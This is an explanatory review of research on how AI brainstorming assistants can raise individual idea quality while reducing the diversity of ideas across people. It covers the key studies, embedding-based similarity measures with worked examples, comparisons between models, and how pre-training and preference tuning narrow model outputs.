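# AI Brainstorming Assistants and the Diversity of Ideas Across People

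## How a group can lose variety while each member improves

Many people now brainstorm with a chatbot such as ChatGPT, asking it for ideas for a gift, a product, a plot or a name. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that answer a request by predicting likely words. Researchers study whether the assistant gives a person better ideas, and also how it affects the range of ideas across many people. It can improve each person's ideas while reducing the variety across the group.

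The best-known illustration is a toy made from a brick and a fan. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity*, Lee and Chung (2024) gave people problems of this kind and had some use ChatGPT, some use a web search and some use neither. Three Wharton School researchers, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch, later compared the answers with each other. Nine people who had each worked alone with ChatGPT named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to *New in Nature*, a summary from Wharton's Mack Institute, where two of the three researchers work.

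Each of the nine people who handed in a Build-a-Breeze Castle had probably improved on what they would have managed alone, and had no way of knowing that eight others had handed in the same thing. Across their experiments, which used GPT-3.5, Lee and Chung found that ideas produced with ChatGPT were more creative than ideas produced with a Google search or with no technology. The gains were modest in some tasks and very large in others, ranging from d = 0.32 to d = 1.88, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reran the analysis from the raw data and got the same results. Their rerun checked the calculations but didn't test new people.

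Individual quality is how good one person's output is judged to be, usually by raters who score its novelty and usefulness. Collective diversity is how much people's outputs differ from one another. It is a property of the whole idea pool, meaning all the ideas produced under one condition of a study. Homogenization is a fall in collective diversity compared with people working without the assistant.

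Whether homogenization does any harm depends on what the ideas are for. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, point out that a company looking for a new product cares about its best idea and can discard the rest. The best idea improves with the number of distinct ideas, their average quality and the spread of their quality. Suppose ten people produce one idea each, quality follows a bell curve, and somebody can reliably pick the best idea. The best of ten independent ideas will average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If an assistant raises the average idea by a full standard deviation but leads everyone to the same idea, each person can expect to do better, but the group does worse because its only idea averages 1.0 standard deviation above the old mean. If the ten people instead arrive at two different ideas, the better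 one averages about 1.56, and the group does about as well as it did without the assistant. A large loss of variety can therefore be worth accepting if average quality rises enough.

### How a language model produces an answer

An LLM writes its answer one word or fragment of a word at a time. It takes in the text so far, including the user's request, and assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the most likely piece, and raising the temperature makes it pick less likely ones more often.

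Two people who type the same question into the same assistant are drawing twice from one distribution. If the model gives an idea a one-in-ten chance, about ten of every hundred people who ask will receive it, even though none of them copied anyone. People working without the assistant each draw on different material, such as their own jobs, childhoods and half-remembered adverts. Meincke made a similar point about ChatGPT, telling Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that repeated sessions yield fewer distinct ideas because they "all come from the same underlying distribution." How narrow that distribution is depends on the model and its training.

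Users also contribute to the overlap. The Wharton researchers noticed that participants often gave ChatGPT similar prompts, as might be expected when everyone has the same problem to solve. There is also some evidence that people add little to ChatGPT's answers. Prochazka and colleagues used the time people spent on a response as a measure of effort, and in the one experiment they checked, they found no significant correlation between time and creativity among ChatGPT users (r = −0.079). Time is a crude measure, since a slow response may include a break. But if most users do pass on the model's suggestions nearly unchanged, their pool of ideas is close to a set of samples from the model.

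People ask chatbots much more varied questions outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, and that people roughly double the number of distinct tasks they have tried within six months of signing up. Every difference in a request changes the probabilities the model uses to generate its answer. An experiment in which everyone faces the same problem therefore closely resembles a class doing the same assignment, or firms pursuing the same customers, but is less representative of other chatbot use.

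The number of people involved is still very large. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users, CTV News reported. By December, ChatGPT alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). A Pew Research Center survey from February 2026 found that about half of US adults use chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Use is concentrated on a few products. Some 44% of adults use ChatGPT and about a quarter use Google's Gemini, while around one in ten or fewer use Claude, and the same is true of Grok.

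Brainstorming is a common use of AI. In AP-NORC's July 2025 poll, *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025), 40% of US adults said they had used AI to generate ideas. Among people under 30 who use AI at all, 22% said they do so several times a day. When Pew asked how chatbots affect people's own creativity, about one in five said they help and 11% said they hurt. Such answers can give some indication of the quality of each person's ideas, but they can't reveal homogenization because people don't see the ideas others came up with.

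### The tasks

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of exercises, several of them older than chatbots. In the alternative uses task, a person lists as many uses as possible for an ordinary object, such as a brick or a tyre, and researchers count the uses and score their originality. In the divergent association task, a person names ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible, and a computer scores how different their meanings are. Both tasks take a few minutes, so researchers can easily collect large samples, but neither closely resembles the work people do in their jobs.

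One common task is to come up with product ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues asked for new products for college students that would sell for under $50, and they define an idea as a match between a need and a solution. In one of their examples, a student noted that high heels are painful to walk in for long and proposed a shoe whose heel folds down or comes off. Potential customers can say whether they would buy such a product, which is a more demanding test than asking a rater whether it seems creative. The other common task is writing short stories. Some writers get plot ideas from a model and some don't, readers score the stories, and the researchers compare the stories with one another.

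How much homogenization a study can find depends partly on the task. One of the experiments that the Wharton researchers reanalysed showed no clear drop in diversity, and they suspect the task was too constrained to allow much variety in any condition. An open-ended task allows more variety to begin with, so diversity can drop further.

### Examples and groups before chatbots

People converged on each other's ideas long before 2022. Psychologists use the word "fixation" for people's tendency to produce ideas that resemble an example they have seen. In the classic demonstration, *Design Fixation* (1991), David Jansson and Steven Smith gave engineering students and professional engineers design problems, such as designing a spill-proof coffee cup. Some participants also saw a sample design. They used its features more often than participants who hadn't seen it, even when a feature was a flaw,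 such as a drinking straw that the instructions had ruled out.

A chatbot's suggestion is an example of this kind, but a chatbot can give many people roughly the same one, so they get stuck in the same place. When each person sees a different example, they may still get stuck, but in different places, and the pool of ideas stays varied. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) proposes that AI-assisted stories are similar because a suggestion that seems novel to each writer becomes a shared reference point once all of them receive something like it.

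Talking to other people can hold ideas back too. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, held that people think up far more ideas in a group than alone. Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block tested this at Yale in 1958. They compared groups of four who brainstormed together with "nominal" groups, made by pooling the lists of four people who had worked separately and counting any duplicate once. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas. In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe traced much of the loss to the fact that only one person can speak at a time. While the others wait, they forget their ideas or drop them. When the researchers put people in separate rooms but let them speak only when nobody else was speaking, output fell in much the same way.

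Brainwriting, in which people write ideas down and pass them round instead of saying them aloud, is one way to avoid the queue to speak. Researchers tried out an LLM in this setting early on. In *AI-Augmented Brainwriting* (2024), five student teams added ideas from GPT-3, a model from 2020, to their own. All five chose a project that came from the model or combined its ideas with theirs. Half the students said it gave them a fresh or wider perspective on the problem, and about 30% complained that it was redundant and lacked creativity.

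Working alone doesn't guarantee variety either. Terwiesch and colleagues cite earlier findings that people without the right incentives stick to familiar approaches, and that repeated practice at creative tasks can make ideas less novel.

"People without AI" can mean strangers working in separate rooms, a meeting, people who have just looked at an example, or people with a search engine, and there is no reason to expect the same diversity from each. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that the most unique concepts in the toy study came from people who combined their own ideas with web searches, so outside information does not necessarily narrow a pool of ideas. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) compared AI pools with 100 ideas from separate Wharton MBA students, not from one group's list. Most of the AI pools each came from a single GPT-4 session. The human pool is therefore a demanding standard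 for the model, since a hundred ideas from one session have more in common with one person's list than with a crowd's.

### Whose variety, and variety of what

The divergent association task measures variety within one person's list of words, which is easily mistaken for variety across a group. Someone who answers with words as far apart in meaning as "volcano", "mortgage" and "sparrow" gets a high score. If a thousand people gave the same ten unrelated words, all of them would score highly, but the collective diversity would be zero. Two people can also give narrow lists that have nothing in common, for example if one lists only things to build with a brick and the other only things to break with it.

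A result about the variety within one person's list, or within one chat session, doesn't necessarily hold across a population. The instructions to human participants in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) concern variety within a list. People write ten short ideas, read a warning that ideas are often more alike than their owner realises, and revise them to be as different as possible. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) measured variety both within lists and across people. Over successive rounds, the lists of people who had help from an LLM became less varied, while the lists of people without it held steady. But in the rounds where help was available, ideas sampled across different people were about equally different in every condition. In the persona study, where the model suggested plots as different characters, each character's plots resembled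 one another, and the plots varied more between characters.

Wording can also distort measures of variety. Nine toys called Build-a-Breeze Castle share a name and, presumably, a concept. But two people could describe the folding heel in almost entirely different words, and a chatbot could describe two unrelated products in the same smooth, upbeat style. A measure that picks up style would overstate the variety between the heel descriptions and understate it between the products. This matters because people often use chatbots to rewrite ideas they already have. Terwiesch and colleagues tested whether wording affected measured quality by having an AI rephrase human ideas in its own style. Customers were about as willing to buy the products as before, but whether such rewriting affects measured similarity depends on the measure.

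A useful test of homogenization therefore has to compare the ideas themselves across different people. It also needs a fair baseline for what those people would have done without an LLM, such as thinking alone, searching the web or sitting in a meeting. It can then measure whether, and by how much, people who take ideas from an LLM end up with more similar ideas than they would have had otherwise.

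## How the similarity of ideas is measured

A pool of 100 ideas contains 4,950 pairs, which is more than most researchers can have people judge. Most studies therefore compare the ideas by computer, using some method of scoring how similar two texts are.

### From text to angles

The usual starting point is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. A model trained on large amounts of text produces the list, and its training places texts with similar meanings close together. The Wharton researchers use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, which gives each idea 512 numbers, while a popular OpenAI model gives 1,536. It helps to picture each list as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The cosine similarity of two ideas, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

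cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Negative values are possible but rare in practice.

*Prompting Diverse Ideas* gives examples from its product ideas for students. A mug that heats drinks and a desk lamp with a study timer have a similarity of 0.36. A "MiniMend Sewing Kit" and a "QuickFix Clothing Repair Kit" have a similarity of 0.82.

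### Averaging over a pool

The simplest score for a whole pool is the mean pairwise cosine similarity. For n ideas:

mean pairwise similarity = (sum of cos(a, b) over all pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Some papers, such as *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), report one minus this figure and call it diversity or mean distance.

Centroid similarity compares each idea with the average of all the other ideas in its pool:

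centroid similarity of a = cos(a, average embedding of the other n − 1 ideas)

Researchers then take the mean of these scores across the pool. On both measures, a higher number means less diversity.

A third measure uses a minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects every idea to the rest, directly or through others. The distance between two ideas is one minus their cosine similarity, and a tree for n ideas has n − 1 links:

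tree dispersion = (sum of the distances along the tree's links) / (n − 1)

Here a higher number means more diversity.

Suppose each idea is an arrow of length 1. The ideas of three people without an assistant point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and those of three people with an assistant point at 0, 20 and 40 degrees. Without the assistant, neighbouring ideas have a similarity of 0.5 and the outer two have a similarity of −0.5, so the mean is 0.17. With the assistant, neighbouring ideas have a similarity of 0.94 and the outer two have a similarity of 0.77, so the mean is 0.88.

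Centroid similarity compares each idea with the average of the others. In the unassisted pool, the average of the ideas at 60 and 120 degrees is at 90 degrees, so the idea at 0 degrees scores 0. By symmetry, the idea at 120 degrees also scores 0. The idea at 60 degrees scores 1 because it lies in the same direction as the average of the other two, which brings the mean to 0.33. In the assisted pool, the outer ideas score 0.87 each and the middle one scores 1, for a mean of 0.91.

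| Measure | Unassisted ideas (0°, 60°, 120°) | Assisted ideas (0°, 20°, 40°) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Mean centroid similarity | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Tree dispersion | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The unassisted pool is more diverse by all three measures. But the gap between the pools is 0.72 for pairwise similarity and 0.58 for centroid similarity, because the middle idea has a centroid similarity of 1 in both pools, however far apart the outer ideas are. A reported rise in similarity therefore means little unless the measure is also given.

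### Counting distinct ideas

A company may care more about how many different products it has to choose from than about the average similarity of its ideas. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* counts an idea as new if its similarity to every earlier idea is below 0.8, a cut-off the researchers chose after some testing.

By this rule, the three unassisted ideas above are all distinct, but the number of distinct assisted ideas depends on their order. In the order 0, 20, 40 degrees, the second and third ideas are each too close to the one before, so the count is one. If the idea at 40 degrees comes second, it is compared only with the idea at 0 degrees. Their similarity is 0.77, which is low enough for both to count, so the count is two.

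The Wharton reanalysis of the brick-and-fan toys used a rule that doesn't depend on order. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, by Yuting Deng, Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia, describes the method as linking every pair of ideas above the cut-off and treating each connected group as one concept. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that 6% of the ChatGPT users' toys were unique, compared with 100% of those from people working unaided. But linking can join two ideas that aren't alike through a chain of small steps. For example, it would put the assisted ideas at 0 and 40 degrees in the same group.

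Repeats can also help researchers estimate how many distinct ideas a prompt could yield. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond in a similar way, by marking the ones they catch and counting how many they catch again. The simplest version assumes that a prompt can yield T ideas, all equally likely. N requests will then produce about T(1 − e^(−N/T)) different ideas, so researchers can count the different ideas and solve for T. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* estimates that GPT-4 can produce about 3,700 product ideas from a plain prompt. Such estimates are probably too low, because models produce some ideas far more often than others and the rare ones may never appear in the sample.

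Long before embeddings were available, people measured the diversity of ideas by sorting them into categories and counting the categories. In *Electronic Brainstorming With a Chatbot Partner*, "Legalize abortion and euthanasia" contains three categories (legalising, abortion and euthanasia), and a later idea from the same person, "Making abortion accessible", adds only one. *Stimulated by Novelty?* uses a grid of 12 goals by 10 means, which gives 120 possible categories. In both studies a second person coded a sample of the ideas, and agreement on diversity was high, at 0.88 and 0.96 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement. Both studies counted categories within one person's list, but the same coding can show how many people in a pool had the same concept.

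Human coding also provides a check that doesn't depend on embeddings. *Directed Diversity* (2021) tested software that used embedding distances to choose prompts for people writing fitness messages. Judging the results only by embedding distances would have been circular, so the researchers also sorted the messages into themes by hand, counted the themes, and looked at how rare each one was.

Deng and colleagues used LLMs to do most of the sorting. Each fitness product received one of nine health goals, one of nine psychological needs and one of ten product forms. A portable dumbbell set for holidays, for example, is strength equipment, meets a need for convenience and has a traditional form. The labels give three scores: the number of the 28 categories that a pool of ideas covers, the number of the 810 possible combinations it covers, and the average number of dimensions on which two ideas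 differ. Two models assigned the same label about 77% of the time. The pooled ideas of 99 people, ten from each, covered all 28 categories, so more varied ideas could not have raised their category count.

### Wording, length and topic

Deng and colleagues prefer categories to embeddings because embeddings pick up wording as well as meaning. One of their human participants suggested eating more fruit and vegetables daily and another suggested eating plenty of fruit every day, but the two ideas had a similarity of only 0.37. An LLM's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71. This second example is less clear-cut because both products combine sensors, tracking and an app, so an investor might well count them as one idea, although someone choosing gym equipment would count them as two.

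Terwiesch and colleagues tested how much of the gap in similarity between human and AI ideas came from style by having an LLM rephrase all 400 of their product ideas and measuring the gap again. About 80% of the gap remained when GPT-4 had worked without examples, and 90% when it had seen some, so wording accounted for a modest part of it. Wording can matter more when the text contains more than the idea. Dong and Yakura (2026) found this with metaphors in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, where the result changed when they also embedded the writers' AI-polished explanations.

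Length causes trouble mainly for measures based on repeated words. One such measure is how much a file containing all the texts shrinks when compressed, since repetitive text takes up less space. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) applied it to news stories. Full articles of about 450 words shrank by a factor of 2.6, and human-written summaries of about 50 words by a factor of 2.3. By this measure the articles were more repetitive, though they covered the same events as the summaries. The paper concludes that conclusions about diversity are unreliable unless they account for length. Cutting every text to the same length is a crude solution that discards the ends of longer texts. An embedding-based score in the same comparison had a different weakness, as it barely varied between human and machine text.

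The topic of the prompt also affects measured similarity, because answers to one question share a subject and much of its vocabulary. In the datasets that Terwiesch and colleagues compared, human ideas had a mean pairwise similarity of 0.11 when people imagined the consequences of unusual events and 0.38 when they proposed sustainable businesses. GPT-4's answers to the first task had a similarity of 0.27, so they were much less diverse than human answers to the same task, but they would seem more diverse if compared with the human business ideas. A fair comparison therefore needs the same question in both conditions, or the same mix of questions if there are several.

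Scores from different embedding models aren't interchangeable, and *Prompting Diverse Ideas* warns that changing the model could alter the results dramatically. Some models also give most texts scores within a narrow range. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) measured centroid similarity on a scale of 0 to 100. Scores for the unassisted stories spanned only 8.1 points, so an increase of less than one point was about a tenth of that range.

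### Pool size and repeated comparisons

Mean pairwise similarity is relatively safe to compare across pools of different sizes because, as *Scanvas* (2026) points out, it is an average over all pairs and isn't directly determined by the number of ideas. The share of distinct ideas is much more sensitive to pool size, since each new idea is more likely to repeat an earlier one as the pool grows. Deng and colleagues found that 48% of GPT-4o's fitness ideas were distinct concepts in a pool of 990, compared with 86% in samples of 100 from the same pool. For people, the share was about 99% in both cases. Tree dispersion also tends to fall as a pool grows, because ideas in the same space then have closer neighbours.

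Centroid similarity depends on pool size in a less obvious way. Averaging many ideas cancels out what is peculiar to each and leaves what they have in common, so an idea will look more like the average of many others than like any one of them. If every pair has the same similarity s, and there are m other ideas in the pool, the centroid similarity is:

s√m / √(1 + (m − 1)s)

With s = 0.25, this gives 0.25 for a pool of two ideas, 0.43 for ten and 0.49 for 100. The value approaches √s, or 0.5, as the pool grows. Someone who compared 100 assisted ideas with ten unassisted ones would therefore find homogenization even if every pair in both pools were equally similar.

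Statistical tests are also difficult because the similarity scores are not independent. In a pool of 100 ideas, each idea belongs to 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so one very odd idea lowers 99 scores. An ordinary t-test on the pairs would treat all 4,950 scores as independent. Terwiesch and colleagues first average the similarities for each idea, which leaves one score per idea, but every score still depends on the same other ideas. This seems unlikely to explain their main result, where mean similarity was 0.22 for people and 0.41 for GPT-4. It is a more serious concern for a dataset where the figures were 0.17 and 0.19 and 42 students produced a total of 774 ideas.

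Resampling doesn't automatically solve this. Deng and colleagues drew 100 groups of ten people from the same 99 participants and ran t-tests on the groups' scores. The groups overlap, and drawing 10,000 instead would make the p-values far smaller without adding any participants. A permutation test is safer. It shuffles whole participants between the conditions, keeping each person's ideas together, and checks how often chance produces a gap in the pool's score at least as large as the observed one.

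### Checks against human judgement

Two recent papers tested whether these scores match what people mean by "similar." In *StructSim*, Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) showed 12 people with engineering experience a design idea and two variants of it, and asked which variant was closer to the original. Standard embeddings matched the majority's choice in 51% to 52% of the comparisons, barely better than chance. Yang and colleagues' own method matched it in 87%. This method uses an LLM to break each idea into its purpose, mechanism and implementation, marks which parts are central, and compares ideas part by part.

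The coin-toss figure is hard to interpret on its own because many of the variants were designed to separate features that normally go together. When both variants changed the implementation but only one kept the core mechanism, embeddings agreed with the experts 94% of the time. When both kept the core mechanism and only one kept a supporting feature, agreement was 5%. A score that far below chance suggests that something in the wording consistently skewed the embeddings toward the wrong variant. Agreement was also only 60% on what should have been the easiest comparison, between a variant that kept both the mechanism and the implementation and one that kept neither. Embeddings therefore seem able to detect some large differences in how ideas work, but are unreliable for finer ones.

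The choice of similarity measure matters when people use it to select ideas as well as to score them. Yang and colleagues had an embedding method and a structural method each pick ten ideas that would add the most variety to an existing set of 40. Experts rated the embedding picks 2.1 out of 5 for novelty relative to the set, and the structural picks 3.4.

Embeddings did better in the second test. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, asked 11 people whether a user would find two responses meaningfully different, using 105 pairs from seven kinds of task. The correlation with the majority's answer was 0.63 for a measure of shared vocabulary, 0.78 for embeddings, and 0.90 to 0.94 for LLMs told what kind of difference matters for each task. But most of the LLMs' advantage came from simpler tasks. For creative writing, embeddings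 had a correlation of 0.79, and two of the three LLM judges did worse. The people also agreed with each other least often about creative writing.

LLM judges also have practical drawbacks. Yang and colleagues note that an LLM's verdicts can change from one run to the next or with the order of the items, and that comparing every pair in a large pool is expensive. Human judges aren't a perfect standard either. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* cites earlier evidence that people tend to confuse the quality of texts with their diversity.

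Both tests used only text written by LLMs, so they can't show whether embeddings mistake human writers' varied phrasing for different ideas. This is the main worry when comparing people with and without an assistant. The rephrasing test by Terwiesch and colleagues provides more direct evidence on this.

### When a count and an average disagree

Mean pairwise similarity can fall even when people converge on fewer ideas. If four people's ideas lie at 0, 40, 80 and 120 degrees, their mean similarity is 0.36, and with a cut-off of 0.8 they have four distinct ideas. If an assistant then moves two of them to the idea at 0 degrees and the other two to the idea at 120 degrees, only two distinct ideas remain. But the mean similarity falls to 0.00, because the two ideas are far enough apart to outweigh the duplicates, so the pool looks more diverse on average. This could happen in practice if a model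 kept making the same few suggestions and they were very unlike each other.

The opposite can also happen. If every idea moves closer to the rest but none becomes a duplicate, the average similarity rises while the count of distinct ideas stays the same. Deng and colleagues' data contain a case like this. When GPT-4o answered as a range of ordinary people and revised its ideas to be more different, 100% of its concepts were distinct, compared with 98.8% for real people. But the real people's ideas were more diverse by centroid similarity, scoring 11.6 against 10.1 (the score is 100 minus the similarity, so higher means more diverse). The count could hardly separate the two pools because both were close to its maximum.

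Measures that show a gap in the same direction can still differ on its size. Deng and colleagues applied five measures to the same samples of human ideas and default GPT-4o ideas, and divided each gap by the typical spread between samples. The result was 4.6 for the share of distinct concepts, 5.0 to 6.8 for the three category scores and 16.4 for centroid similarity. The last figure is large because centroid scores barely change from one sample to the next, so dividing by their spread turns a gap of 4.5 points on a 100-point scale into 16.4. Embeddings don't always inflate the gap, since the share of distinct concepts, which gave the smallest of the five results, is also based on embeddings.

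Jain and colleagues argue that the right amount of variety depends on the task, and they sort requests into eight kinds. Everyone who asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country should get the same answer, but "name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers. Solutions to a maths problem can use different methods but should reach the same result, while riddles should differ in their creative elements, not just their vocabulary. A general similarity score measures difference in the same way for all these tasks.

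Neither a count nor an average measures whether the missing ideas were any good. A hundred strings of random letters would count as a hundred distinct ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues write that "Diversity is not a goal in itself", and they checked how much customers wanted the products that were unlike any of GPT-4's. The further a human idea was from the closest LLM idea, the less willing customers were to buy it, and distance had no significant relationship with how novel they found it. People and GPT-4 produced exactly the same number of ideas that were above the median for both novelty and purchase intent. Many of the ideas that only people had were therefore not very promising, at least for student products under $50. But these are tendencies across a few hundred ideas, and a company that needs only one success might still find it among the ideas that GPT-4 missed.

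## What language models produce on their own

To find out how much a model narrows the range of ideas by itself, researchers can test it without users. They ask the model the same question many times, ask that question of people working without a model, and compare the range of ideas in the two sets of answers.

### Product ideas from students and from GPT-4

Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 product ideas from a 2021 MBA course, taught before chatbots were common, with 200 from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. For half of GPT-4's ideas, the prompt included as examples six student ideas that had done well in other classes. College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product, with about 20 ratings per product. Average purchase intent was 40% for the students' ideas, 46% for GPT-4's ideas without examples and 49% for those with examples. The gap was wider among the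 top 10% of ideas, where 35 of the 40 came from GPT-4.

GPT-4's ideas were also much more alike than the students', with mean similarity scores of 0.41 and 0.22. Giving GPT-4 examples raised its score slightly, to 0.43. Its ideas were this similar even though the researchers showed it summaries of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them, which wouldn't happen with a hundred separate users. When they asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for only one idea per session, diversity (one minus the mean similarity) was 0.45, compared with 0.68 when it listed many ideas in a session and 0.77 for the students. Asking for one idea per session gave the least varied pool of any approach they tried, and it is also the closest to many people each taking the first suggestion.

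The gap also appears outside student products. Terwiesch and colleagues combined their own data with data from three other studies, and in all five datasets the AI ideas were more alike than the human ideas. The smallest difference was d = 0.38, between GPT-3 and Dutch students thinking of uses for an object. The largest was d = 5.54, between GPT-4 and people proposing sustainable businesses. That value is so high partly because similarity scores vary little within a pool. In raw similarity scores, the average gap was 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14).

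Terwiesch and colleagues suggest that complex, open-ended tasks produce the widest gaps. This is plausible, but the smallest gap comes from the only dataset that used GPT-3, so the model may explain some of the difference.

Longer texts show a similar pattern. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, cite Moon, Green and Kushlev, who compared college essays and found that those by GPT models were more alike than those by people and contributed fewer new ideas.

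### Newer models

Terwiesch and colleagues gave the student-product task to eight other models, released between June 2023 and February 2025. Seven of them produced more varied ideas than the original GPT-4. Three came close to the students' score of 0.77, with GPT-4 Turbo at 0.76 and Gemini Pro 2.0 and DeepSeek R1 both at 0.75. Newer models didn't always score higher. GPT-4 Turbo dates from April 2024, while o3-mini, from January 2025, had the lowest score of all at 0.50 because it kept proposing desk organisers.

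These scores come from long lists, and a model can get better at varying a list while still starting every list with similar ideas. Deng and colleagues tested this by comparing only the first idea from each person or session. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 of the 28 fitness-product categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions and 9.1 for ten Gemini 3.1 Pro sessions. Ten sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol, which they tested in August 2026, averaged 4.2. A single idea already covers three categories (a health goal, a need and a form), so ten people asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a fitness product would nearly all have got the same kind of idea first.

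Deng and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol at a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might change the result. However, a broader comparison is consistent with their finding. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used 25 measures of content and form and found that, between 2024 and 2026, outputs from the same model became more alike, but outputs from different models did not.

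### Switching to a different model

If each model has its own habits, people might restore variety by using different chatbots. Wenger and Kenett tested this idea with 22 models and 102 people. Both groups completed the divergent association task, the alternative uses task for five objects (a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants) and a word-association task called Forward Flow, in which each word has to follow from the last. Wenger and Kenett chose these tasks because the answers are words or short phrases, which leaves little room for a shared writing style to make the models look alike.

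*Large language models are homogeneously creative* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026) found that language models' individual answers were at least as original as people's, but the models' answers were much more similar to each other than people's were. Because models from the same company may resemble each other, the statistical tests used only seven models, each from a different developer, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. Asking the models to be more creative increased the variety slightly, but not to the human level.

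Terwiesch and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They mixed 25 ideas from each of four companies' models, and the pool's diversity score of 0.763 was statistically indistinguishable from the students'. But GPT-4 Turbo, the best single model, scored 0.756 alone, so mixing added very little to it and mostly protected against picking a less diverse model like o3-mini. The two studies also measured different things. Wenger and Kenett joined all of a participant's answers to a prompt into one text before comparing it with the others, so two models would count as alike if each gave a varied list but the lists resembled each other. If lists from different models overlap this much, combining them probably wouldn't add many new ideas.

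*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real chats, collecting 50 answers per model to each request. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had a mean similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

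Much of the similarity between answers comes from their responding to the same question. Jiang and colleagues gave only the scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference point. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) provides a more useful comparison, with scores for answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

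Counting the metaphors avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river metaphor in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of the answers they re-examined from the original study. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Neither their study nor the original has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that an LLM had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett's study is therefore better evidence that models' answers are less varied than people's, particularly as they also planned a check against human answers collected in person before chatbots spread.

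### Why the answers converge

Developers train their models on much of the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of whether models' legal judgements match people's, points to large shared collections such as those derived from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. It adds that models tend to share a basic design, a training objective and similar tuning methods. Jiang and colleagues suggest that some models may have learned from text that other models wrote. These factors could explain why competing companies' models give similar answers, but the evidence is circumstantial because these studies didn't train models on different data to see whether their answers became less similar. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause.

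Training also pushes models towards likely text. In pre-training, the first stage, a model predicts a passage piece by piece and incurs a penalty of −log p for each piece, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 40% of passages about time go on to mention a river, the model should ideally give a river a 40% chance. Pre-training therefore doesn't have to make a model's output narrower than the text it learned from, but it does blend millions of authors into one distribution. Deng and colleagues give the example of a birdwatcher, who might propose a hiking app that plans routes around seasonal migration. Birds make up a tiny share of what people write about, so a model is unlikely to suggest them to anyone who doesn't mention them.

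Preference tuning can narrow the distribution further. In this later stage, people compare answers and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. Deng and colleagues draw on *Verbalized Sampling* (2026), in which Jiayi Zhang and colleagues argue that raters favour typical text even when it is no better. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus α log p, where p is its probability before tuning and α is the strength of the raters' taste for the familiar. Tuning balances this score against staying close to the original model, and β is the weight on staying close. The best solution is then:

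probability after tuning ∝ p^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality/β)

Among equally good answers, only the first factor matters. Suppose four such answers start with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If α equals β, tuning squares these probabilities and rescales them to 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. If α is four times β, the most common answer rises to 79% and the rarest almost disappears. A mild preference in each comparison can therefore remove most of the variety, even though the raters did not dislike the answers that disappear.

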